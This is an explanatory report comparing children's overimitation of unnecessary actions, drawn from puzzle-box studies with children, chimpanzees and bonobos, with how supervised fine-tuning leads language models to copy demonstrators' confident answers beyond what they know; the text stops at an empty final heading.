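# Overimitation in children and the copying of demonstrators' knowledge in supervised fine-tuning

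## Imitation, fine-tuning and the comparison between them

Overimitation is copying steps that the copier could see are unnecessary. Psychologists have studied it mostly in young children. In a typical case, an adult shows a four-year-old a clear plastic box with a sticker inside. The adult taps the lid twice with a stick, opens a small door at the front and takes the sticker out. Because the box is clear, the child can see that the tapping moves nothing. The adult then puts the sticker back and hands over the box, and the child taps the lid twice before opening the door.

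Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also learn partly from demonstrations. Suppose a company pays a writer to answer a request for a short biography of a minor nineteenth-century botanist. The writer looks her up and produces four confident, accurate paragraphs that include her birthplace, her teachers and the year she died. The company then trains a model on those paragraphs. Before this training, the model had no usable information about the botanist and gave a different birthplace each time someone asked. The training still pushes it to produce the writer's paragraphs. When a user later asks about another obscure botanist, the model writes four equally confident paragraphs, with a birthplace that matches no record.

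Both scenes are invented, though researchers have studied cases similar to each. In both, the learner copies something from the demonstrator that the demonstration was not meant to teach. Whether the similarity goes deeper depends on exactly what the learner copies and why. The terms used in both fields are ambiguous, so they need to be defined first.

### Imitation, emulation and overimitation

The definitions here come from Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues' review of 54 studies, *‘Over-imitation’* (2019). They define imitation as faithful and intentional copying of actions the learner has observed, and emulation as bringing about the same result without necessarily copying the demonstrator's method. Psychologists often call the demonstrator "the model", but this report uses "demonstrator" to avoid confusion with machine learning models. A child who ignores the stick and goes straight for the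 door is emulating. In *Emulation, imitation, over-imitation and the scope of culture for child and chimpanzee* (2009), Whiten, McGuigan and colleagues define emulation more narrowly, as learning only about the results of what others do.

Overimitation is the imitation of actions that an observer can perceive are causally unnecessary for the goal of the demonstrated sequence. Horner and Whiten first reported it in 2005, from an experiment with puzzle boxes, and Lyons, Young and Keil named it in 2007.

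The word "perceivably" excludes cases where the child cannot see whether an action matters. If the box is opaque, the child cannot tell whether the tapping releases a catch inside, and copying everything is a sensible way to find out how the box works, which Hoehl and colleagues count as learning about objects. But the condition concerns what the learner *could* see, not what the learner concluded. Hoehl and colleagues point out that a child who has grown up around remote controls might well believe that moving a bolt on the outside of a clear container does something to the reward inside. By the definition, that child still overimitates despite having a false belief about the bolt. The definition therefore leaves open whether children who copy useless actions think the actions work.

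The definition also covers only actions that contribute nothing to the result. Switching on a lamp with the forehead is odd, but it does turn on the lamp, so copying it is related to overimitation but doesn't count as it. Hoehl and colleagues use "faithful imitation" as the umbrella term for both kinds of copying.

Finally, an action is unnecessary only relative to a goal. Tapping the lid doesn't help a child get the sticker, but it is necessary if the child takes the goal to be doing the task the way people here do it. Adults follow many conventions of this kind. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* gives the examples of clinking glasses before drinking and bowing in greeting, which would puzzle a newcomer who looked only for mechanical effects.

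Some researchers objected to the prefix "over" because it suggests that children add actions of their own, when in fact they copy very exactly. They proposed "indiscriminate imitation" or "blanket copying" instead. Hoehl and colleagues keep the word because it is already widely used, but warn that it doesn't imply the behaviour is harmful or maladaptive. "Over" means only that the child copies more than the goal at hand requires. They consider the behaviour normally highly functional. One argument for that view, which they trace to Whiten and others, is that a young child cannot see how most tools and devices work, but adults' deliberate actions usually serve some purpose, so copying all of them is a low-effort way to learn techniques, even if the child occasionally copies an unnecessary tap.

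*The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children* defines overimitation less neutrally, as a *failure* to exclude unnecessary actions, which suggests that the child tried to filter them out. That may turn out to be right in some cases, but it builds a disputed explanation into the definition.

### Pretraining, the base model and supervised fine-tuning

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To predict the word after "The capital of France is", the model has to have stored something about Paris. A language model learns most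 of what it can state about the world this way, without anyone entering facts one by one.

Pretraining produces a base model, which has only practised continuing text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, since lists of questions also occur in its training text. To make the model answer reliably, developers use supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts, pair each with an example response, and train the base model further to reproduce those responses. The demonstrators who supply the responses are either human annotators or other language models (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024, *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*). According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), SFT is often followed by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model using people's judgements of its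 own outputs.

What SFT optimises fits on one line. Call the prompt $x$ and the demonstrator's response $y$, made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots, y_T$. The model produces text one token at a time, so the probability that it would produce the whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns "make this probable" into a quantity to minimise, the loss:

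$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes the loss as training the model to make the expert's answer a likely completion, token by token.

In the botanist example, suppose that each word of "born in Tartu" is one token, and that the base model gives "born" a probability of 0.9, "in" 0.95 and "Tartu" only 0.01 because it has no information linking her to that town. Using natural logarithms, the tokens contribute about 0.11, 0.05 and 4.61 to the loss, so "Tartu" accounts for about 97% of the total. Training also pushes hardest on "Tartu", because in the standard set-up the push on a token's score is proportional to one minus its current probability, which is 0.99 for "Tartu" and 0.1 for "born".

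The loss contains no term for whether the model knows what it has to produce. The 0.01 partly reflects the model's ignorance, but the loss only measures how far it is from 1. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target at every position as a distribution that gives probability 1 to the demonstrator's token and 0 to every other token. This target is the same whether or not the model could already name the town, and it gives 0 to any word that might have opened an admission of uncertainty. A low probability is also not a clear sign of ignorance, because the model might know the town but have expected the sentence to begin differently. The loss does not distinguish unexpected wording from a missing fact.

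The same loss would also push the model towards "I don't know where she was born" if the writer had put that, even if the model had learned the answer in pretraining. A response that declines to answer or admits to not knowing is called a refusal. In plain SFT, what the model knows can affect the target only if somebody chooses or rewrites the examples with that in mind.

Nobody can read off a model's parameters which facts it knows, so researchers define what a model knows by testing the base model. Gekhman and colleagues ask it the same question many times, with varied prompts, and class a fact as known if the right answer appears at least once and as unknown otherwise. This is an estimate from behaviour, and asking differently might change how some facts are classified.

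*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) connects SFT to behaviour cloning, an older method in robotics and control that learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. It also points out that, averaged over all the responses an expert might give, minimising the SFT loss has the same solution as minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence between expert and model, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The ideal result is a model that responds exactly as the expert would. But the expert's responses depend on what the expert knows. To copy the writer's behaviour exactly on every possible botanist, the model would need the writer's knowledge of every botanist or the writer's access to a library, and a few thousand example responses supply neither.

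The examples do contain a lot of information about manner. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stick to What You Know* that a factual example signals both how to answer and what facts to state, and that SFT also shapes when a model answers, in how much detail and how confidently. If a model picks up the manner more easily than the facts, it could learn to guess while sounding like an expert.

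### Two meanings of "hallucination"

The usual word for a language model's false statements is "hallucination", and the studies of fine-tuning use it for two different things.

The more familiar meaning is an unsupported claim, one that a model presents as fact without the knowledge to back it. The second botanist's birthplace is an example. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, uses the word roughly this way, for fluent content without factual support.

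The other meaning is a forgotten fact, which the model gave correctly before fine-tuning and gets wrong afterwards. For example, a base model might name Canberra as the capital of Australia, while the fine-tuned version names Sydney. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) explicitly adopt this definition in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The definition is based on the model's answers, and they allow that some of these errors may come from damaged recall, with the fact still stored somewhere in the parameters.

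Forgotten facts and unsupported claims both look to a user like confident false sentences, but researchers have to measure them differently. They find forgotten facts by comparing the same model before and after training, on questions it used to get right. They usually find unsupported claims by checking a model's output against outside evidence. This test is imperfect because it detects whether a claim is false, rather than whether the model had any basis for it. It misses a lucky guess about the botanist, and it flags an error that the model absorbed from a bad web page in pretraining, even though fine-tuning didn't cause it. Becker and colleagues' glossary defines an "unsupported" claim as one that retrieved evidence does not back and an "unknown" claim as one that the base model lacks, so a claim can be either one without being the other.

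The meanings also shift within single papers. Gekhman and colleagues start from the conjecture that training a model on facts it lacks teaches it to assert ungrounded things, which concerns unsupported claims. They then measure how accurately the fine-tuned model answers test questions from its existing knowledge, as a proxy for hallucination, which is much closer to measuring forgotten facts. The proxy may be fair, but a treatment could help with one problem and do nothing for the other, or make it worse. For example, a model that refused every question would make no unsupported claims, but it would also stop giving the answers it used to get right.

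Another kind of error is easily mistaken for forgetting. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses "semantic illusion" for a wrong answer from a model that answers an equivalent question correctly, with no training in between. The model gets the answer wrong because of how the question is worded, not because it lost the fact during fine-tuning.

### The question

In *Imitation versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) describe large language models as "efficient imitation engines" and compare them directly with children. They distinguish faithful transmission, which passes on what other people say or do whether or not it fits the world, from truth-seeking, which tests ideas against the world and revises them. On their account, language models do the first. Children do both, though developmental psychologists disagree about how much of each. Overimitation looks like pure transmission,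 but children also interpret what they see in terms of the demonstrator's goals, and often leave out what looks like a mistake. Yiu and colleagues were writing about the models of 2023, and later models also get a good deal of training from ratings and checkable answers, which is not imitation. The fair comparison is therefore between children's copying and supervised fine-tuning, which is one stage of a model's training.

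Comparing overimitation in children with supervised fine-tuning raises two questions. The first is what the learner copies besides the behaviour the instructor meant to teach. The second is whether children and models copy these extras for the same reason.

The surplus step with the box is the tapping, which anyone watching can point out. The surplus in the biography is harder to locate. Unlike the tap, the birthplace is useful, since it is true and the user asked for it. The trouble comes from supplying a birthplace at all, and in a flat, certain tone, which suited a writer who had looked it up but does not suit a model with nothing to go on. This surplus depends on the difference between what the writer knew and what the model has learned, so finding it requires testing the base model as well as reading the four paragraphs. "Overimitation" is therefore an awkward word for what happens in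 SFT, because it is unclear what would count as the model being able to see that a step is unnecessary. The model's scattered answers about the botanist are evidence that it lacks the information, but the SFT loss does not use that evidence.

A child can skip the tap, and some do. Those who copy it may think it works, take it for a rule, or want to be like the adult. SFT has no equivalent of skipping, because each parameter update goes in the direction that makes the demonstrator's tokens more probable. For a model, then, we can look only for causes, meaning things in the examples or the training that lead to false statements later. One possible cause is behaviour cloning, in which the model picks up the habit of answering whether or not it has the knowledge. Another is interference, in which new facts damage stored facts with similar internal representations. Errors from cloning are a kind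 of copying, so it makes sense to ask how they resemble a child's. The parallel with the child and the box would fail for errors from interference, which are a side effect of storing new facts.

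## The transparent puzzle box: children and apes

The example of the child who taps a clear box is simplified from a real experiment, which was mainly about chimpanzees. Earlier researchers had found that chimpanzees imitate in some tasks and emulate in others, especially tasks with tools. Horner and Whiten (2005), in *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children*, suspected that the difference depended on whether the animal could see what the tool was doing.

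The experiment used two puzzle boxes, identical except that one was opaque and the other transparent. Each had a hole in the top behind a bolt, and a hole in the front behind a small door. The front hole opened into a sloping tube with a reward at the bottom. A barrier inside the box kept any tool put into the top hole from reaching the tube. The demonstrator always performed the causally irrelevant actions first. She hit the bolt, pushed or dragged it out, put a metal rod into the top hole and struck the barrier. She then opened the door, put the rod into the front hole and pulled out the reward.

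The participants were 12 chimpanzees aged two to six, at an island sanctuary in Uganda, and 16 children aged 41 to 59 months, from two nurseries in Scotland. The chimpanzees worked for food and the children for a cartoon sticker. Each participant watched three demonstrations before the first attempt and one more before each of the next two, then went through the same routine with the other box. Half of each species started with the opaque box and half with the transparent one. Horner and Whiten scored the share of all rod insertions that went into the useless top hole, and reported these medians:

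| Group | Opaque box | Transparent box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, transparent box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, transparent box first | 80% | 75% |

Chimpanzees that started with the opaque box copied many of the useless actions, then dropped nearly all of them once they could see inside. Those that started with the transparent box ignored the top hole and mostly kept ignoring it with the opaque box, probably because they remembered what they had seen. The children behaved much the same with either box. Those who started with the transparent box provide the clearest evidence, because they could not have carried over a habit from the opaque one. The percentages are shares of insertions, so 75% does not mean that a quarter of the children refrained. Each row covers only six chimpanzees or eight children.

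Only the right-hand column is relevant to overimitation, since the opaque box hid that the top actions did nothing. Had Horner and Whiten used only the opaque box, with no animals already familiar with the mechanism, they would have seen two species copying at roughly similar rates and might have concluded that both imitate. The opaque box is still useful because it shows that the chimpanzees could reproduce the top actions, so they did not leave them out on the transparent box for lack of ability.

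Even with the transparent box, participants could not see the reward, because the tube was black in both boxes and the experimenters wrapped the chimpanzees' food in black plastic. They could see the rod hit a barrier, but to understand why that mattered, they had to know that a tool must touch an object to move it. Horner and Whiten used two further tests to check whether the chimpanzees knew this. In the first, the chimpanzees chose between two rakes, only one of which could reach a piece of food. They chose correctly in a median of 80% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, a clear panel blocked one of the choices, and they chose correctly in 75%. Horner and Whiten did not give the children these tests, and relied instead on earlier research showing that children of this age can tell which parts of a device matter.

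### Bonobos and gestures

Clay and Tennie (2018), in *Is Overimitation a Uniquely Human Phenomenon?*, set out to fix a weakness in the chimpanzee result. Chimpanzees already know how to poke sticks into holes, so a chimpanzee that pokes the top of an opaque box may have learned only where to poke. The same is true of the children, so the stick task cannot distinguish copying an action from copying a location.

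Clay and Tennie therefore used hand gestures that moved nothing. They tested bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are but seemed more likely to imitate because they are more tolerant of one another and more attentive to others. In one version, the demonstrator rubbed the back of her hand in circles on the lid of a small wooden box, then raised the hand beside the box and rotated her wrist four times. In the other, she traced a cross on the lid with a finger, then ran the finger around the groove. In both versions, she then opened the box and handed over the reward inside. After three demonstrations, each participant got two minutes with a replica that could not be opened, so that an easy success would not cut the copying short.

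The researchers recruited 77 children aged three to five at a science museum in Birmingham, five of whom refused to take part. Of the 27 who saw the rubbing and rotating, 21 copied at least one gesture, as did 21 of the 26 who saw the tracing. None of the 19 children who saw no gestures produced any of them. At a sanctuary near Kinshasa, 46 bonobos saw the gestures, and none copied any. They pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box instead, and ten gave it back to the experimenter, which looked rather like a request for help.

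The box was wooden and hid its workings, so a child might conceivably have thought that rubbing the lid did something. That explanation is less plausible for rotating a wrist in the air, so the gestures are clearer evidence that children copy the action itself. The bonobo result is harder to interpret. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees performed the useless actions when they could not see inside their box and dropped them when they could. The bonobos never copied a gesture under any condition, so their result does not show that they saw the gestures were pointless. They may not pick up gestures from a human at all, and Clay and Tennie leave open whether they were unable or unwilling.

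The human demonstrator could also have affected the results, because the children were watching their own species and the bonobos were not. Clay and Tennie reply that untrained chimpanzees failed to copy novel actions even from other chimpanzees in two earlier studies. They also cite a review of 23 comparisons in which human demonstrators did not seem to account for the species differences. Some apes raised or heavily trained by people do copy actions, so the claim is limited to what untrained apes do spontaneously. That limited claim has held up. Researchers have also failed to find overimitation in orangutans. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, disputes several other supposed differences between humans and apes but accepts that evidence of apes copying visibly irrelevant actions is still lacking.

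### From infants to adults

On the puzzle box, older children copy irrelevant actions more than toddlers do, though one might expect the opposite. McGuigan and Whiten (2009), in *Emulation and "overemulation" in the social learning*, gave transparent and opaque boxes to children of 23 and 30 months and found that most of them emulated, doing only what was needed to get the reward. The mean proportion of irrelevant actions they copied was 0.16 in the younger group and 0.18 in the older.

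McGuigan and Whiten take this as evidence against the view that one- and two-year-olds imitate blindly. But the toddlers also emulated with the *opaque* box, where they could not have seen which actions mattered, so working out the mechanism can't be the whole explanation. A toddler who could not remember a long sequence might produce the same pattern. Even among Clay and Tennie's children, who were older, those who copied only one of the two gestures usually copied the second, which the researchers attributed to memory.

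Infants behaved similarly. For *I wanna be like you (2025)*, psychologists at Concordia University in Montreal tested 73 infants aged 16 to 21 months on three boxes, each with a toy inside. The experimenter opened each box twice with three actions, one of them useless, such as tapping the lid. The infants copied the useless action in about 16% of trials on average, and 41% of them did so at least once. They copied the useful actions 89% of the time, so they were watching and willing to copy.

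The low rate depends partly on scoring. When the psychologists also counted near misses and useless actions that came after the toy was out, the share of infants who copied at least once rose to 71%. But some of the apparent copying may be ordinary play, since infants bang and shake boxes anyway and the study had no comparison group that saw no demonstration. Copying was also so rare on one box that the infants who did it counted as statistical outliers, and the psychologists lowered the rate from about 8% to the reported zero by removing them.

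The Concordia group also tested whether infants overimitate because they generally prefer their own kind. They showed the infants a video of a woman and a robot holding identical soft toys, then presented both toys as if the two figures were offering them, and noted which toy each infant reached for. The choice did not predict overimitation, but this is weak evidence against a social motive. The infants reached for the robot's toy about as often as the woman's, so the task may not have detected a preference for humans. If it didn't, it could hardly show that infants with a stronger preference copy more.

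Overimitation becomes much more marked at around age three, though Horner and Whiten saw no difference between their three- and four-year-olds. *The direct perception hypothesis* cites a three-year-old who twisted a useless pin 161 times. Overimitation keeps increasing into school age. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton tested 94 children aged five to eight with familiar objects that required very little causal reasoning, and the older children copied more. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* reports that adults reproduce useless tool actions more faithfully than preschoolers do. Inexperience with objects is therefore a poor explanation on its own, since adults have far more experience than preschoolers.

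### Outside the laboratory

A child in these studies watches a friendly adult do something odd, sometimes three times, and then gets a turn. The child could reasonably conclude that the adult wants it done her way. In Horner and Whiten's pilot, children told the experimenter that the game was about copying and were keen to show how well they could do it. In the main experiment, she therefore told the children to do whatever they thought necessary to get the sticker, then left the room while a hidden camera recorded them. They still copied her, and typically put the bolt and door back before calling her in, which removed the visible evidence of what they had done.

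Leaving the room doesn't remove every pressure to copy. Hoehl and colleagues list several reasons why children might copy more in a laboratory than in everyday life. Children may want to do well or to prove that they were paying attention. The objects are new and the mood is playful, so children may assume that the game has rules, and there is no penalty for being slow. In one experiment the paper describes, children passed useless actions from one child to the next more faithfully when the first demonstration had been playful than when it had been serious. An adult often stays to watch as well, as in Clay and Tennie's study, and they concede that her presence probably encouraged the children to copy.

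Studies of children who believe the testing is over have given conflicting results. Lyons, Young and Keil found in 2007 that three- to five-year-olds kept copying the useless actions, even under time pressure. McGuigan and Robertson found in 2015 that children of about the same age switched to the efficient method once the experimenter said the experiment was over, although most had copied the useless actions during it.

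The best test so far hid the experiment from its participants. Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put a transparent puzzle box among the interactive games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor approached, a researcher posing as another visitor went through the useless and useful actions once, pulled out a card, laughed at what it said, put everything back and wandered off. Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the card out themselves, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of 121 people who had seen no demonstration. Of the 84 copiers, 78 also removed the bolt the same way the researcher had, whether by pushing or dragging it. When asked afterwards, none said they had suspected an experiment.

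The comparison group shows that people left to themselves mostly ignore the top of the box, which Horner and Whiten could not test because all their participants saw a demonstration. The groups were not properly random, though. Some visitors meant for the demonstration started playing before the researcher could begin, and Whiten and colleagues moved them to the comparison group. They also recorded only people who got the card out, so anyone who fiddled with the bolt and gave up is missing from both groups. Neither problem looks large enough to produce a gap between 84% and 15%.

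So overimitation does not require a wish to please a watching demonstrator, at least on this box. The zoo result is weaker evidence of how often people copy useless steps when doing so has a real downside, because a row of games on a day out is still a playful setting where a few wasted seconds hardly matter.

Whiten and colleagues found no difference between children aged 4 to 9, those aged 10 to 15 and adults, but their scale would easily miss the rise with age. It ran only from 0 to 2, and the median score was already 2 in every age group that saw the demonstration.

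### Other cultures

Most of this evidence comes from children in rich Western countries. When Nielsen and Tomaselli tested San children in Botswana and South Africa, they found little difference between them and children in Brisbane, and suggested that overimitation might be a universal human trait. A later study with two Aboriginal Australian groups had similar results.

Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, thought the claim premature because the San and Aboriginal communities had lived beside Western society, and under pressure from it, for generations. They took a transparent box to the rainforest of the Central African Republic, where the Aka live mainly by hunting and gathering and have little contact with Western influences. The Aka's neighbours, the Ngandu, are farmers who send their children to school and place more importance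 on respect for elders. A man from the participant's own community demonstrated four useless actions and two useful ones, three times.

Among those who got the reward, 60% of Aka children aged four to seven emulated, compared with 15% of Ngandu children. Berl and Hewlett put the figure for Western children of similar age at zero. The demonstrator said "Watch me" and stayed beside the child throughout, so a lack of social pressure probably doesn't explain the low rate of copying. The samples were small (only 19 Aka children saw the demonstration), but the gap is wide enough to count against the idea that children everywhere overimitate to the same degree. Copying may also vary within cultures. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation* reports that boys copy useless actions more than girls across cultures, though Horner and Whiten saw no such difference among their eight boys and eight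 girls.

Aka adults behaved quite differently from Aka children. Ten adults saw the demonstration, and 11% of those who succeeded emulated, which must be one of nine. If these small groups are typical, the Aka begin to overimitate later in life than children in Dundee or Brisbane do.

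## Do children think the useless actions work?

A child who pulls a useless bolt out of a box may know that it is useless, or may have concluded from watching an adult that it matters, and her behaviour looks the same either way. Psychologists at first generally assumed that children copied useless steps for social reasons or out of habit. In *The hidden structure of overimitation*, Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argued instead that children copy these steps because they form false beliefs about how the object works.

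### Automatic causal encoding

Lyons and colleagues propose that when children see an adult act on a new object on purpose, they automatically take each deliberate action to be part of what produces the result, and revise their idea of the object to fit. They call this automatic causal encoding. An adult watching a colleague use an unfamiliar coffee machine may make a similar assumption, that the buttons she presses are the ones that matter, but children do this automatically.

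Learning from an adult's deliberate actions usually serves a child well, but when the adult includes a step that does nothing, the child learns that the step is necessary. This happens even with a transparent box, because the child gives more weight to the adult's deliberate action than to what she can see. The account may also explain why toddlers copy fewer useless steps than preschoolers do. Lyons and colleagues expected overimitation to increase from infancy into early childhood, as children rely more on other people to learn about causes.

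If Lyons and colleagues are right that children think the useless steps are necessary, children should find it very hard to stop copying them. A child who copies to please an adult should drop a useless step once the adult makes it clear that he doesn't want it, but a child who thinks the step is necessary will keep it even when trying to be efficient. Lyons and colleagues therefore gave children several strong reasons to leave the useless steps out.

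### The feather and the jar

The study began with 63 children aged three to five and eight familiar, see-through containers, each with a toy dinosaur inside. The experimenter tapped the side of the first container, a plastic jar, with a feather, then unscrewed the lid and took out the dinosaur. He then asked whether each action had been necessary. He praised correct answers and corrected wrong ones by opening the jar again without the feather. He gave no feedback on the last two containers, which served as the test. Among children aged four and over, 76% got both right, compared with 41% of the younger ones.

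The experimenter then brought in new objects, which were also mostly transparent and had a toy turtle inside. He opened each one once, using both useful and useless steps. He told the child to get the turtle out "however you want" and left the room. A comparison group of 62 children had the same training but never saw him open the new objects.

Lyons and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, where the odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. On the Puzzle Box, where the useless step was to remove a red bolt, the odds that a child would do it were 147 times as high after the demonstration as without one. On the Cage, where the useless step was to turn a wire basket halfway around, the odds were 21.9 times as high, and on a third object, the Dome, they were 5.1 times as high. Few children who saw no demonstration used the useless mechanisms,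 so the objects were not too difficult for children of this age.

Children who had done best in training copied just as much as those who had done worst. Lyons and colleagues conclude that children who could easily spot a silly step on a jar were unable to do so on an unfamiliar object. But the test recorded only what children did with the new objects, so a child who knew that the bolt did nothing, and moved it anyway because the experimenter had, would have produced the same result.

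How they copied is more informative. Some children had seen the experimenter turn the basket by an awkward handle close to its axis. Of those who then turned it themselves, 78% found an easier way, usually a handle on the side. They kept the useless step but did it efficiently, as one would expect if they thought the basket had to turn and didn't mind how. Children who just enjoyed copying the experimenter would have had more reason to use the awkward handle.

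### When the experiment seems to be over

After the test, the experimenter told each child that the study had finished and gave them a prize. An assistant brought the objects back in, supposedly for the next participant. The experimenter then pretended to worry that the assistant had forgotten to put the turtles back. He said he was in a hurry, asked the child to check, and turned to other work.

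Copying did not fall significantly on the Cage or the Dome, although the drop on the Dome came close (the test statistic corresponds to p ≈ 0.07, and the usual threshold is 0.05). It clearly fell on the Puzzle Box, but children still moved the bolt four times as often as the comparison group, with an odds ratio of 6.9. Together, these figures imply that about half of the children in the follow-up moved the bolt, compared with roughly one in eight of the comparison group. Assuming the same comparison rate in the first test, its odds ratio of 147 implies that about 95% of children moved the bolt then. Copying on the Puzzle Box therefore fell by about half once children thought the experiment was over.

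Lyons and colleagues emphasise the copying that remained, which is hard to explain as politeness. But the drop in copying is a problem for their account unless the children had since learned that the bolt did nothing. Opening the box earlier would not have taught them this, because a child who pulls out the bolt and then gets the turtle sees what she would expect if the bolt mattered. Some children may have forgotten the step, since they had seen it only once and had handled other objects in between.

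After the usual training, the experimenter took out the jar and feather again and warned another 29 children that he might do something equally "silly and extra" with the new object. He told them to leave out anything like that, and reminded them after the demonstration. They still copied about as often as children who had received no warning. Each child saw only one of two objects, so there were about 15 children per object and a modest reduction could have gone unnoticed. But the warning didn't stop the copying, and a child who only wanted to please the experimenter would presumably have left the bolt alone.

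In *Developmental changes in the influence of conventional and instrumental cues on over-imitation*, Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan (2016) reported more mixed results from a later experiment, which tested 185 children aged three to six on a transparent puzzle box. The experimenter introduced the demonstration to some children as "how to get the toy out" and to others as "one way" to do it. Afterwards, she told some of the "one way" group that part of what she had done was silly and asked them not to do it. The older children often copied the useless steps whatever she said, but the youngest copied them only when she had said "how". The effect of this small change in wording on the youngest is hard to explain if young children automatically encode every deliberate action as a cause.

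### The igloo

Children may copy this stubbornly just because they like doing what adults do, not because they think the actions work. If so, they should copy a useless action however absurd it is. To test this, Lyons and colleagues built an object called the Igloo, which had two halves and a removable connector. The experimenter performed a useless action on one half and then took a turtle out of the other. Some children saw the halves joined, and others saw them standing apart. These were the same 29 children who later received the warning about silly steps.

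When the halves were joined, a child could suppose that the action on one affected the other, but when they were apart, the action could work only at a distance. Even three-month-old babies are surprised when one object seems to affect another without touching it, so Lyons and colleagues predicted that children would not come to believe that the separated halves were linked.

The odds of copying were 5.3 times as high when the halves were joined as when they were apart. When the halves were apart, children did not perform the useless action significantly more often than children who had seen no demonstration.

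The experimenter and his actions were the same in both conditions, and only the connector differed. A child who wanted to please him, be like him or keep a copying game going therefore had as much reason to copy in either condition. But children copied less when the gap meant the action could not have an effect. This counts against any purely social account, and it means the children must have been thinking about causes at some level.

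This is the best evidence for automatic causal encoding, but it comes from only 29 children, and the difference is barely significant (p = 0.04). In a sample this small, the lack of a significant difference from the comparison group doesn't show that the rates were equal. Removing the connector broke a possible causal link, but it also turned one object into two, so a child who wanted to do the task properly might have thought the first half wasn't part of it. Contact also can't be a general limit on what children copy, because many of the children in Clay and Tennie's study copied gestures that included rotating a wrist in the air.

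### Racing a puppet

In *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (2011), Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues had children race an orangutan puppet, so every useless step gave the puppet an advantage. The children still performed these steps, and they did them faster over repeated rounds.

That looks like the behaviour of children who want to win and think there is no shorter way to the prize. But they might have thought the useless steps were part of the rules and that skipping them would be cheating, like cutting across the middle of a running track. The race was meant to make copying unattractive, but it may also have given children this new reason to copy.

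In the 2011 paper, children also copied only the actions that the adult performed on purpose. Automatic causal encoding predicts this, since an accidental knock doesn't show how a device works. The result is equally consistent with children learning rules, because rules don't usually include accidental actions.

Keupp, Behne and colleagues (2015) describe how a child could know that a step does nothing and still regard it as essential. On this view, she understands that only the useful step produces the result, but in some situations she takes the whole sequence to be one conventional activity that includes the useless step, as a toast includes clinking glasses. She would then keep the step in a race, and might also keep it after a warning about "silly" actions, because she doesn't consider it silly.

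### Asking the children

A more direct method is to ask the children, as Kenward, Karlsson and Persson did in 2011. After five-year-olds had watched a demonstration, but before they took their turn, the researchers asked them whether they would perform the useless action and why. According to *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, only 10% gave a causal reason, and the other 90% could not explain why they would do it.

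Few children said that the action helped to get the reward, though that would have been an easy answer if they believed it. However, five-year-olds can't always put their beliefs into words, and Lyons and colleagues describe children as revising their causal understanding *implicitly* and never claimed that the false belief was conscious. The analysis also left out children who did not copy, so it cannot show whether they would have answered differently.

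The 90% fit best with a weaker version of the causal account. A child may assume that an adult probably had a reason for a deliberate action, such as moving the bolt, without knowing the reason or believing that the bolt releases the turtle. It then makes sense for her to copy everything at first and later drop whatever turns out to be unnecessary, which Whiten and colleagues call "copy-all, refine later".

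Marsh and colleagues questioned five- to eight-year-olds only after the children had taken their turns. The tasks used ordinary boxes, blocks and paper, with no mechanism for the children to misunderstand. In each of the five tasks, the demonstrator added one useless movement, such as tapping a lid twice or sliding a box along the table and back. Although the experimenter told the children to reach the goal as quickly as they could, 62% copied at least one of these movements.

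The children then saw the actions again, in person or on video, and rated each on a scale from 1 to 5, with a smartly dressed man at the sensible end and a clown at the silly end. On average, they rated the useless actions 1.4 to 2.2 points sillier than the useful ones, depending on the task. Children who had copied a useless action rated it as *sillier* than those who had left it out did. If children copied because they thought the action worked, the copiers should have rated it as less silly.

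The difference between copiers and the rest is shaky, though, because it is exactly at the usual threshold (p = 0.05). The analysis also treated each child's five attempts as separate observations, which can make a result look stronger than it is. The ratings came after the copying, so children who stroked the lid of a box may have learned by doing so that it had no effect. It is safer to conclude that children who copied a movement were no more likely to think it sensible.

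*The role of context in “overimitation”* offers an explanation for the pattern, if it is real. When an action clearly can't serve any further purpose, an observer may infer that the movement is itself the goal. A child who sees that tapping the lid doesn't help get the toy duck out might therefore be more inclined to tap, because the child infers that the adult wanted to tap for its own sake.

Marsh and colleagues also varied whether children saw the demonstrator in person or on a laptop. Those who saw her in person copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless movements, against 1.2 for those who saw the video. Infants generally learn less from video, which could explain the gap, but Marsh and colleagues point out that this weakness reportedly fades by about age three. Because the objects and movements were the same in both conditions, a purely causal account can't explain the difference.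 A purely social account has much the same problem with the Igloo experiment, where the demonstrator stayed the same and changing the object altered how much children copied.

### Copying in company

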